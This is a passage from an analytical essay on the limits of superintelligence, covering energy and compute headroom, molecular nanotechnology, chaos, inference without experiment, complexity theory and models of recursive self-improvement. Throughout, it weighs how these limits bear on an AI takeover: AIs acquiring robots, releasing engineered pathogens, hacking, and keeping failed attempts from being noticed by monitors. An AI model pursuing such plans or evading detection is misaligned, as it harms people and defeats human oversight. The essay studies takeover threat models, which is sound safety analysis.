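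The brain uses roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. At Landauer's limit, that is enough for about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that a low-precision arithmetic operation takes about ten erasures, because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out, and the intermediate steps lose a little more information. So a computer that erases information in this way could do at most about 7 × 10^20 such operations a second on 20 watts.

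Carlsmith found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second would be enough to match the brain. A computer at Landauer's limit, using no more power than a brain, could therefore do between 7,000 and 70 million times the arithmetic needed to match one. If matching the brain takes 10^15 operations a second, the figure is 700,000.

This comparison is loose, because neurons do not do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and Carlsmith was estimating what would be enough for a computer to match the brain, not measuring what the brain does. He describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations. He puts the probability that matching the brain would take more than 10^21 operations a second below 10 per cent, but if it did, the apparent surplus would vanish. Landauer's limit also covers only the energy needed to erase information. Real computers spend energy on moving data and on switching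 quickly and reliably, and they often run short of memory or communication speed before arithmetic. On the other hand, engineers might get below the limit with reversible computing, which avoids erasing information.

Present chips do about 10^13 operations per joule, according to Davidson and colleagues. At that rate, 10^15 operations a second, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, would take 100 watts, as much as five brains use. If his figure is about right, the brain is only modestly more efficient than a good chip, and both could in principle be improved enormously. But doing 700,000 times as much arithmetic would not make a machine 700,000 times as intelligent, even if intelligence could be measured that way.

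### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Forethought, try to estimate how far AI could improve before it reached physical limits. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts better software as though it were more hardware. If a new method trains an equally good model with a tenth of the calculation, effective compute has risen tenfold, or by one order of magnitude. Their estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation.

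| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 13, from a range of 9 to 17 | Models can become as efficient at learning as people, and then 4 to 12 orders of magnitude more efficient |
| Chip technology | About 2 with the present kind of chip, or about 6 in all near Landauer's limit | The present kind can improve about 200-fold, and an operation takes ten erasures |
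| Chip production using energy collected on Earth | About 5 | AI's share of electricity rises 100-fold, and solar power increases the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production using energy collected in space | About 9 more | Solar collectors capture everything the sun gives out |

The total is about 24 orders of magnitude using energy collected on Earth, and 33 using all of the sun's.

Physics supports some of these figures much better than others. Landauer's limit is a real physical limit, and astronomers know how much energy the sun gives out. The software figure rests mostly on judgement. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes 10^24 calculations. They then assume that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10^29, because they suppose it would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The gap between 10^24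 and 10^29 accounts for the first five orders of magnitude, which would only bring the machine level with people. The other 4 to 12 are based on the idea that humans spend little of their lives in concentrated study, learn from poor material and have brains that evolution designed blindly. These reasons are sensible, but the top of the range is 100 million times the bottom. The three researchers call their work a rough note and say that progress could slow long before it reached any physical limit.

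Much of the remaining room for improvement would also be useless to an AI that was still trying to take over. Increasing the world's energy supply 3,000-fold would mean covering a large part of the planet with solar panels, and an AI able to do that would already have taken over. The improvements that could matter before then are in software, which needs no new factories, and to a lesser extent in chips. How quickly anyone could make them depends more on economics than on physics.

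### Limits on any machine

In a report first published in June 2026 and since revised, Genewein and colleagues say they expect AI to pass human intelligence, but that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". They include a table of its fundamental limitations, some of which concern what an AI could know or calculate and three of which concern the physical world.

The first entry, fundamental physics, includes Landauer's principle, the speed of light, Bremermann's limit on how fast matter can compute, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information fits into a given space with a given amount of energy. Bremermann's limit is about 10^50 bits a second for each kilogram of computer, which is too high to constrain anything engineers might build. The speed of light matters more, because a signal needs at least 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth. To a mind thinking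 10,000 times as fast as a person, this would feel like more than eleven minutes, so two such minds on opposite sides of the world could not hold a normal conversation. But the delay would do little to help their human opponents, who could not send signals any faster and would take much longer to decide what to send.

Some experiments, such as those on living organisms, economies or the weather, have to run in real time because nobody can simulate them precisely enough. Kelly made the same point about living cells. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed would wait for what felt like 50,000 years. Large simulations also take time, although faster computers shorten them.

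In their entry on physical manipulation, Genewein and colleagues note that some logically possible arrangements of matter cannot exist within a finite space or with finite energy. Those that can exist still take time, energy and materials to build. Of the limits they list, this one bears most directly on a takeover, because an AI would have to obtain metal to build an army of robots.

*From AGI to ASI* does not calculate where these limits would stop a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is not easy to predict from the limits whether one could cure ageing, simulate a full human brain or return the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. No known physical law forbids any of these, but all of them might still prove too difficult.

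Physical law is more informative where existing technology is already close to a limit. On energy, for example, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* predicts that even a superintelligence's best power stations would be of a kind that humans had at least considered. It would have to draw its energy from the same sources as people do, such as sunlight, fuel and the heat of the Earth, and its heat engines would obey the same limit on efficiency. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned less than 1 per cent of the energy in its coal into useful work. The best gas power stations now manage about 60 per cent, so no amount of intelligence could get twice as much electricity from the same gas. Computing, by contrast, is still more than a million times away from Landauer's limit.

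### Building with molecules

Molecular nanotechnology is a good test of the argument from physical possibility, because its supporters have made that argument for forty years. It also appears in forecasts of takeover. Yudkowsky has used "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic robots made of a diamond-like material, to illustrate how an AI could kill everyone without relying on human industry.

The idea comes from K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed machines called molecular assemblers, which would build things by holding reactive molecules in precise positions. They could also build more assemblers. If each one made one copy of itself in every round, thirty rounds would turn a single machine into about a billion.

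Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, said in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible in our world". His two main objections were that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to work in the tiny space where a reaction happens, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they picked up. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which defends the idea, replies that these objections concern building things by moving molecules mechanically and have nothing to do with whether a machine can copy itself.

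Chemical & Engineering News published the two men's letters to each other in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would move whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in a molecule stay attached to each other without being held. Smalley answered that enzymes work only in water, and that nothing made in water can include steel, copper or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that he was not proposing to use enzymes. He wanted a miniature factory, with conveyors and computer-controlled arms that brought the right molecules together and kept the wrong ones apart.

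Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually not the one you want, and he expected the reactions that would work reliably to make "a very, very short list". He took Drexler's failure to supply a working method as a silent admission that there wasn't one. That went too far, because the lack of a method doesn't show that physical law rules one out. But Drexler's reply that the principles were sound didn't settle whether a nanofactory could be built in practice, and he said himself that building one would take a long engineering effort in many stages.

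In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal traces the history of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. Its members planned to place atoms mechanically on diamond, then build complex structures, run many such operations in parallel and finally make a nanofactory. They hoped to finish all but the last stage by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030.

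Nearly all of their work was theoretical. In one paper they simulated a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool has to form a chemical bond with its cargo to carry it, then break that bond without pulling the cargo back off the surface. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and ripping it away. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five and one with a silicon tip failed every time. A later paper found that the germanium tip worked reliably, but titotal doubts that result. The simulated tools also tended to react with each other, which would be a serious problem in a factory full of them.

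Only one experimental team took part, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is so hard to image that the researchers could not have told whether they had succeeded. titotal guessed that at the existing rate of research, nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. He thought AI would speed up the research less than many people expect, since somebody still has to prepare samples and find out why the last experiment failed. But he considered only the next decade or so and assumed AI would not rapidly improve itself, so his estimate does not show what a superintelligence could do.

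Cowie, Deimert and colleagues at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies have since reported placing pairs of carbon atoms where they wanted them on silicon (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Freitas and Merkle are among the co-authors. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes how the same programme had already removed chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon.

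An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. The company reverses this arrangement by using tall molecules standing on a surface as the tips and moving a flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom.

The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two spots ready to form bonds. They knock off the iodine cap, line up the molecule with the bare spots and bring the two surfaces together, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer on each attempt. According to their simulations, the carbon pair bonds to the silicon, and pulling the surfaces apart breaks its bond with the molecule below. The pair then stays on the chip. All this happens at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

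The team placed the first pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. Adding a second pair beside the first worked 97 per cent of the time. Attaching a new pair to one already in place, which makes a chain of four carbon atoms, worked 92 per cent of the time for the first chain and 84 per cent for a second chain next to it. The team also drew an X with nine pairs.

These results count against Smalley's claim that mechanical pushing mostly produces the wrong reaction. The intended reaction happened most of the time, without water or enzymes. But this success depended on preparing the surface. The same kind of operation on bare silicon without a prepared pattern gave a wide mixture of products, much as Smalley would have predicted. The list of reliable reactions is still very short, and the company itself reported the results.

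A factory would need far greater reliability. At the published rates, the four-step sequence that places eight carbon atoms would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred steps would all succeed about once in 1,400 attempts. The company might learn to correct or avoid mistakes, but a bacterium contains roughly a hundred billion atoms, and the researchers have to move to a fresh molecule for every pair they place. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the company's experiments, cautions that they do not amount to a molecular assembler. The researchers have taken an early step, on silicon instead of diamond, in the plan that Freitas and Merkle hoped to have nearly finished by now.

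### What bacteria prove

Bacteria already do much of what Drexler wanted. They copy themselves, take energy and materials from their surroundings, and use ribosomes to assemble proteins from genetic instructions. So no law of nature rules out microscopic machines that reproduce, and Smalley's claim can be true only of mechanical ones.

Whether a dry machine made of diamond could do the same is a separate question. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but people watched them for thousands of years without learning how to build an aeroplane. Aeroplanes eventually became much faster than any bird, so living things do not mark the limit of what engineers can do. However, no aeroplane can reproduce or feed itself as a bird does. To outdo bacteria, a nanobot would need their ability to reproduce as well as the strength and speed of a machine, and nothing in nature combines these.

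*grey goo is unlikely* examines several differences that might let nanobots outperform living cells. A nanobot could not shape material by melting it, as most 3D printers do, because such a small hot spot would cool at once. Nanobots made largely of a rare element would soon run out of it, and even algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron. Neither objection applies to Drexler's design, which would use carbon and melt nothing, but they show that a machine can obey the laws of physics and still fail for an ordinary reason its designer overlooked.

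An AI might do better to redesign living things than to build with diamond. The existence of biology is much stronger evidence for this route than for diamond, since the machinery already works and laboratories already alter it. But the result would share the weaknesses of living cells, including their need for water and nutrients. Living things also cannot make silicon crystals or copper, a limitation Smalley raised in 2003. An engineered disease like the one Sable releases could kill a great many people, but the AI would still need robots or people to make the chips and cables it runs on.

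## Limits on prediction and on knowledge without experiment

Physical law allows minds far beyond the human, but a mind also needs to know things. Genewein and colleagues' list of limits includes ignorance, imprecise measurement and problems that take too long to compute. More thinking only partly removes these limits. They matter to a takeover if the plan depends on the AI being right about something it has not yet tried.

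### Twelve bounces

A simplified game of pinball shows how quickly a small error can ruin a prediction. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three disks on a flat, frictionless board. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres.

Two balls following almost the same path strike the disk at slightly different angles, because it is curved, and leave in slightly different directions. The difference in direction is at least twice the distance between the balls divided by the disk's radius. After another 5 centimetres, the balls are at least five times as far apart as before. Any error in the ball's position likewise grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

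If the error starts at δ and each bounce multiplies it by k, it reaches E after log(E/δ)/log k bounces. Here k is 5, and 2 centimetres is a sensible value for E, since a ball that far off course could miss a disk it should have hit in the middle.

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 centimetres |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6.2 |
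| A millionth of a millimetre | 10.4 |
| The width of an atom | 11.9 |

Measuring the ball's position ten times as precisely makes it possible to predict only 1.4 more bounces. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

That is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. The principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but it allows more precision for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball, it would allow an error ten million times smaller than an atom. But the extra precision would extend the prediction only from about 12 bounces to about 22, so Heninger's broader point still holds. Systems that magnify errors like this are called chaotic. The weather is chaotic, and detailed forecasts of it lose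 most of their value after about ten days.

### Steering without predicting

Heninger's calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, but Heninger notes that professional players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on their flippers and aiming for ramps that return it to them. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, a reviewer quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired. So even in pinball, Heninger is wrong to claim that nobody can perform consistently well without predicting what will happen.

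Frequent correction can also keep a chaotic system on course. If a player could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow to only about half a millimetre before the player corrected it again. The ball could follow the path indefinitely, even though nobody could have predicted its twentieth bounce from the launch. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives the example of fusion reactors, which use fast control systems to hold a chaotic plasma in place. The commenter argues that faster control, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another.

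However, an AI needs continuing access to correct its course. To steer a government through a crisis, it would have to keep watching events and influencing people while others tried to steer the same events in other directions. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that the AI starts and then leaves alone, particularly if the plan depends on what one official will do on one day several months later.

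An AI could also choose plans that work however the details turn out. A casino makes money without predicting any spin of the roulette wheel, and a fraudster who sends a million emails does not need to know who will reply. Chaos rules out some very intricate plots, but most of the takeover scenarios already described do not depend on such plots.

### What a webcam could teach

Chaos limits predictions about things an AI can observe, and an AI may also lack the relevant observations. In the short story *That Alien Message* (2008), however, Yudkowsky argues that people greatly underestimate how much a powerful mind could infer from very little data.

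The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as brilliant as Einstein are common. Stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that makes sense only from Earth. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and has by then delivered about four million bits of data. Scientists suspect that the pattern is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. More pictures arrive every ten years, and the scientists infer much of the senders' physics.

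The senders are slow, rather dim beings who are apparently simulating humanity. Humans pretend to be stupid, talk the senders into giving them internet access, and trick one into mixing vials whose contents produce nanomachines. For the senders, all this takes three days. Yudkowsky argues that people would be in the senders' position if they built a superintelligence. He claims that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

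The story gives experiment a larger role than this claim suggests. After the first picture, the cleverest people on Earth have two leading theories, and they cannot decide between them in ten years of thought. They can decide within the first 128 bits of the second picture. Humans later learn much of what they know from the senders' physics papers, which report experiments the senders had already done. They also get half a billion years to think during the senders' three days, so they think about 60 billion times as fast.

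### Apples that fall side by side

titotal tests the claim about the webcam in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). He accepts that a superintelligence might learn a lot from the first few frames, including that the world contains solid objects, that they exist in three dimensions and that they speed up as they fall. After that, each new frame adds less. The twenty-first frame of a steady fall contains almost nothing that the first twenty did not.

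Newton's theory says that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10^-12 newtons. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each would move about a millionth of a millimetre. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times as hard as the other apple pulls it. On this evidence, the simplest conclusion is that apples do not attract each other.

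Several other theories fit the video equally well. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might naturally accelerate unless something stops them, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. Even a mind that guessed this would not know how gravity changes with distance. Over a one-metre fall, the Earth's pull increases by about three parts in ten million under Newton's inverse-square law and would increase by nearer five under an inverse-cube law, a difference no webcam could detect.

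Physicists built equipment to decide between such theories. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory by hanging a rod from a wire, placing heavy lead balls near its ends and enclosing the apparatus to keep out draughts. Evidence for general relativity came from a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit and from photographs of stars near the sun taken during an eclipse.

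The spaceship theory slightly supports Yudkowsky's claim, because Einstein started from the resemblance between gravity and acceleration. A mind that knew the mathematics of curved space might well think of general relativity early, and Yudkowsky claimed only that it would be considering the theory. But to use the theory, the AI would need to know that it was better than the alternatives. titotal's illustrations show how it could choose wrongly, since the apple and the grass were both computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

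### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky measures humans against Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from data. It starts with every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. As data arrive, it shifts probability toward the programs that predicted them well.

Genewein and colleagues explain that no method makes fewer total prediction errors than this one, averaged over all the worlds a computer could simulate, with simpler worlds counting for more. This is a strong result, but it does not guarantee the right theory after three frames. Suppose two programs predict the frames equally well and one is ten bits longer. The longer one starts out 1,024 times less probable and stays that way however many such frames arrive, even if it is the true one. Only an observation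 that the two programs predict differently can change the ratio.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Brute-force approximations need rapidly growing amounts of computation for modest gains. AIXI, the ideal agent built on the method, also runs experiments. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores when it expects the knowledge to be useful later.

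Yudkowsky accepts that data set a limit, which is that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Twenty perfectly chosen bits could therefore pick out one theory from about a million equally likely ones. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits, so the quantity of data is rarely the problem, but the data must also bear on the question. titotal gives the example of a camera with its lens cap on, where switching to a better camera would not help.

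Two puzzles have set people a task like the one in the story. In 2022, a contest on LessWrong asked readers to explain an unlabelled file of numbers. *Alien Message Contest Solution* reports that they took two days to find the rule that generated the file, although the organiser had allowed two weeks. The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, but admitted that the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded everything done by the program that produced it.

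The other puzzle came from an art project called A Sign in Space, which transmitted a simulated alien message from a spacecraft orbiting Mars in 2023. According to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024), a community of 5,000 volunteers took ten days to extract the message from the radio data, but it was a year before a father and daughter worked out that it showed five amino acids. Scientific American reports that volunteers had interpreted the same picture of dots as, among other things, a star map, Morse code, molecules and a kind of computer program. In both cases the sender was human and wanted people to find the answer, whereas data from nature is not designed to be understood.

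titotal acknowledges that a real AI would know far more than one with only a webcam. It could look up general relativity in an encyclopedia. But it would lack data when it needed to know something nobody had written down, such as how a new molecule behaves in the body or which guard keeps the spare key.

### Calculating instead of testing

Some facts that no one has recorded follow from known physical laws. Quantum mechanics determines how molecules behave, so in principle an AI could calculate the result of a chemistry experiment instead of running it.

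The exact calculation is too long to carry out for most molecules. Electrons repel each other, so the likely position of each depends on the positions of all the others, and a complete description has to cover every joint arrangement. If each electron can be at any of 1,000 points, two electrons have a million arrangements and three have a billion. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. That makes 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

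Chemists therefore use approximations. The most popular, density functional theory, tracks how densely electrons fill each part of space instead of every joint arrangement of them. Its computing time typically grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so if a calculation for 100 electrons takes a minute, one for 1,000 takes about 17 hours. But the theory includes a term for the electrons' effects on each other that nobody knows how to write exactly, and simple guesses at it can be badly wrong. In the standard form of coupled cluster, a more accurate method, computing time grows with the seventh power of the number of electrons, so going from 100 electrons to 1,000 would turn one minute into 19 years.

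Machine learning has changed this trade-off. In 2025, Meta and its academic partners released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations. A model trained on such data can estimate the forces between atoms thousands of times faster than the original method, though it inherits that method's errors. Microsoft's Skala, also from 2025, is meant to reduce those errors. It is a neural network trained on highly accurate calculations to supply the missing term. It predicted the energy needed to pull small molecules apart to within about one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually want, using roughly as much computation as ordinary density functional theory.

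An AI could use approximate calculations to screen millions of molecules, then test only the best in a laboratory. But predicting what a new molecular machine would do in water, among thousands of other molecules, is much harder than estimating a small molecule's energy. Errors can accumulate over a long simulation, and a learned model is least reliable for materials unlike those in its training data, which may be the ones an inventor cares about most. Quantum computers may eventually make some of the exact calculations practical, but some problems would remain hard even for them.

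### Why worst cases seldom settle the matter

Some sceptics make a more general argument from complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions it can check that quickly. Most experts believe that P and NP are different. If they are, no method, even one devised by a superintelligence, can quickly solve every case of the hardest problems in NP.

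However, the theorem would concern every case, including the worst. A delivery company needs only a good route through its own towns, and for ordinary road distances a fast method guarantees one at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest. Specialists have also found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points. Genewein and colleagues note, in discussing superintelligence, that approximate solutions often work well with far less computation than the worst case requires.

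Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* (2014) gives a wider reply to the claim that complexity theory keeps machines close to the human level. An AI can accept an approximate answer, use more computers, or solve an easier problem that serves the same purpose. Small advantages on many tasks can also add up to a large advantage overall. Any one of these would be enough to refute the claim, but none of them shows how far above the human level machines could get.

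Computer scientists proved that even simplified versions of the protein folding problem are, in the worst case, as hard as anything in NP. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold still learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins accurately, but it could not have done so without experiments, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

Codes are different, because their designers try to make even typical cases hard. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key. A superintelligence might discover a weakness that others have missed. If there is none, thinking harder will not help, though it could still steal the key from someone who had it.

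The theory could also change. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that some problems in NP take exponential time in the worst case with any algorithm. Even a correct refutation would not prove that P equals NP, and a method that is faster in theory may still be too slow to use.

### Would a takeover need trial and error?

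In *That Alien Message*, the vials work the first time, and titotal's argument casts the most doubt on this assumption. He thinks an AI given the same information could have worked out the laws of physics much faster than people did, but not without the experiments.

Suppose a plan has five new technical steps, and the AI's calculations are good enough to give each a 90 per cent chance of working at the first attempt. All five would work first time in 59 per cent of cases, or in 3 per cent if each step had a 50 per cent chance. An AI that could retry failed steps would need about ten attempts on average to complete all five at 50 per cent a step, and about 250 at 2 per cent.

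Each attempt also gives people a chance to notice. If the risk of alerting someone who can stop the AI is 1 per cent each time, the AI has a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten attempts undetected, but only an 8 per cent chance of getting through 250. These numbers are invented, and real attempts would not be independent. Both sides still care about how well reasoning can replace experiment, because an AI that predicts better needs fewer attempts. Better monitoring would increase the risk of detection on each attempt.

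In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter doubts that an AI could design a virus able to kill everyone by computation alone, without many laboratory experiments. Another replies that people designed an mRNA vaccine in two days, even though testing, making and approving it took a year or more. But the designers relied on years of earlier laboratory work, and they did not know in advance how well the vaccine would work. CureVac's mRNA vaccine against the same disease was only about 48 per cent effective in its 2021 trial, compared with about 95 per cent for the two most successful mRNA vaccines.

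An AI only has to outdo its opponents, so it may also win despite its mistakes. For instance, it might need ten experiments to develop a weapon while people need a hundred to develop a defence. How long those experiments would take depends partly on economic factors. But an AI working in secret would also have to obtain equipment and explain failures without arousing suspicion.

Some routes to power would require little secret experimentation. The scenarios of Karnofsky and of Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on large numbers of capable AIs doing work that people already understand. An AI that a company put in charge of a laboratory could run many of its tests openly, as part of its job, and people would notice the danger only if they recognised what the tests were for. Hacking involves trial and error, but failed break-ins are so common on the internet that another might attract no attention.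 The need for experiments protects much better against a hidden programme to invent a new weapon than against an AI that gains power through work people have given it.

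## Economic models of the returns to intelligence

Many forecasts of superintelligence rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and those systems continue the research. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also design better machines, making an "intelligence explosion" certain. The explosion might not happen, however, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Economists have long modelled this problem in ordinary industries, and several have applied their equations to AI.

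### One equation

The simplest version is:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of AI, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much each gain in capability speeds up the next. At r = 0, A rises by the same amount every year. At r = 1, it rises by the same percentage every year. Between 0 and 1, A keeps growing but the yearly percentage shrinks. Above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI's capability to become infinite. The equation would stop fitting at some point before that date, but it could still describe a very large rise first.

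Most of these studies adapt a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers achieve only 1.74 times as much. β measures how much each advance slows the next as ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A stand for the efficiency of its software, meaning how much work it does on a given computer. The research workforce is then the available computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives:

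dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays the same, δC^λ is a constant, so this equation reduces to the first one, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about whether λ is larger than β.

If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, r is 1.3. When efficiency doubles, the AI workforce also doubles and achieves 1.74 times as much. But new ideas become harder to find, which cuts the growth rate to 0.71 of what it would otherwise be. Efficiency therefore grows 1.23 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 19 per cent less time. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

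| λ | β | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 8 weeks | 4.7 years |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6.5 years | 30 years |

In the first row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 5.3 years. The model describes getting more labour from the same chips, not smarter labour. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming smarter.

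### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Nobody has measured λ and β for research that AI does by itself, so economists estimate them from the recent past. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, dividing the first rate by the second gives the ratio of λ to β. They use estimates that both have been tripling each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. But other estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main training stage of the largest models, to tenfold a year for the whole process. With the same growth in effort, the ratio would range from 0.8 to 2.1, so the data do not show which side of the boundary AI research is on.

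Because people still do much of the research, Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much AI has to help researchers before progress can sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On their figures, 1 per cent more research effort eventually makes software 1 per cent more efficient, which adds about 0.065 points to the score. Progress can sustain itself if each point makes research about 15 per cent more productive, because 0.065 points then raise productivity by the original 1 per cent. They estimate that since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs on their own, each point has made research about 9 per cent more productive. At that rate, 0.065 points raise productivity by only 0.6 per cent, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and computers.

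Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and changing one input can reverse the answer. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the gain needed falls from 15 per cent to about 7 per cent per point, and AI has already passed it. If it grows 2.5-fold, the gain needed rises to 18 per cent. They also think AI's help has been increasing, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

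The evidence for that help is mostly indirect. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Mythos Preview put the figure for the company's staff at about four times. Anthropic also reported that each engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though adding more code does not necessarily mean making more progress.

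People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own speed. Research also speeds up less than coding does. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, doing it four times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast.

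### Work that nobody can hurry

Suppose a project takes five years, and one of those years, or 20 per cent, goes on experiments that nobody can speed up. An AI that does everything else ten times as fast finishes in 1.4 years, and one that does it a hundred times as fast finishes in 1.04 years. However fast the AI thinks, the project still takes at least one year, so the greatest possible speed-up is five times. In general, if a fraction s of the original time is fixed, the greatest possible speed-up is 1/s.

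But the fraction can change. A researcher who needed half as many experiments, or could run two at a time, would raise the limit from fivefold to tenfold.

AI research has its own bottleneck, because companies test new ideas by training models on expensive chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, while most of the rest went on experiments and unreleased models. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might achieve little more than a thousand would, though they might need fewer chips if they chose their experiments better. In 2025, two economists tried to estimate how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their results were inconclusive.

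AI may also speed up some parts of the research but not others. Code that already runs at half its maximum speed can only get twice as fast. If AI keeps improving one stage of training while another stays slow, the slow stage soon accounts for most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that AI could get better at tasks in general without getting better at the ones that hold up AI research.

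### Why infinity needs ever-shorter cycles

Improvement is continuous in the growth equation, but real AI systems improve in steps. Each system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period.

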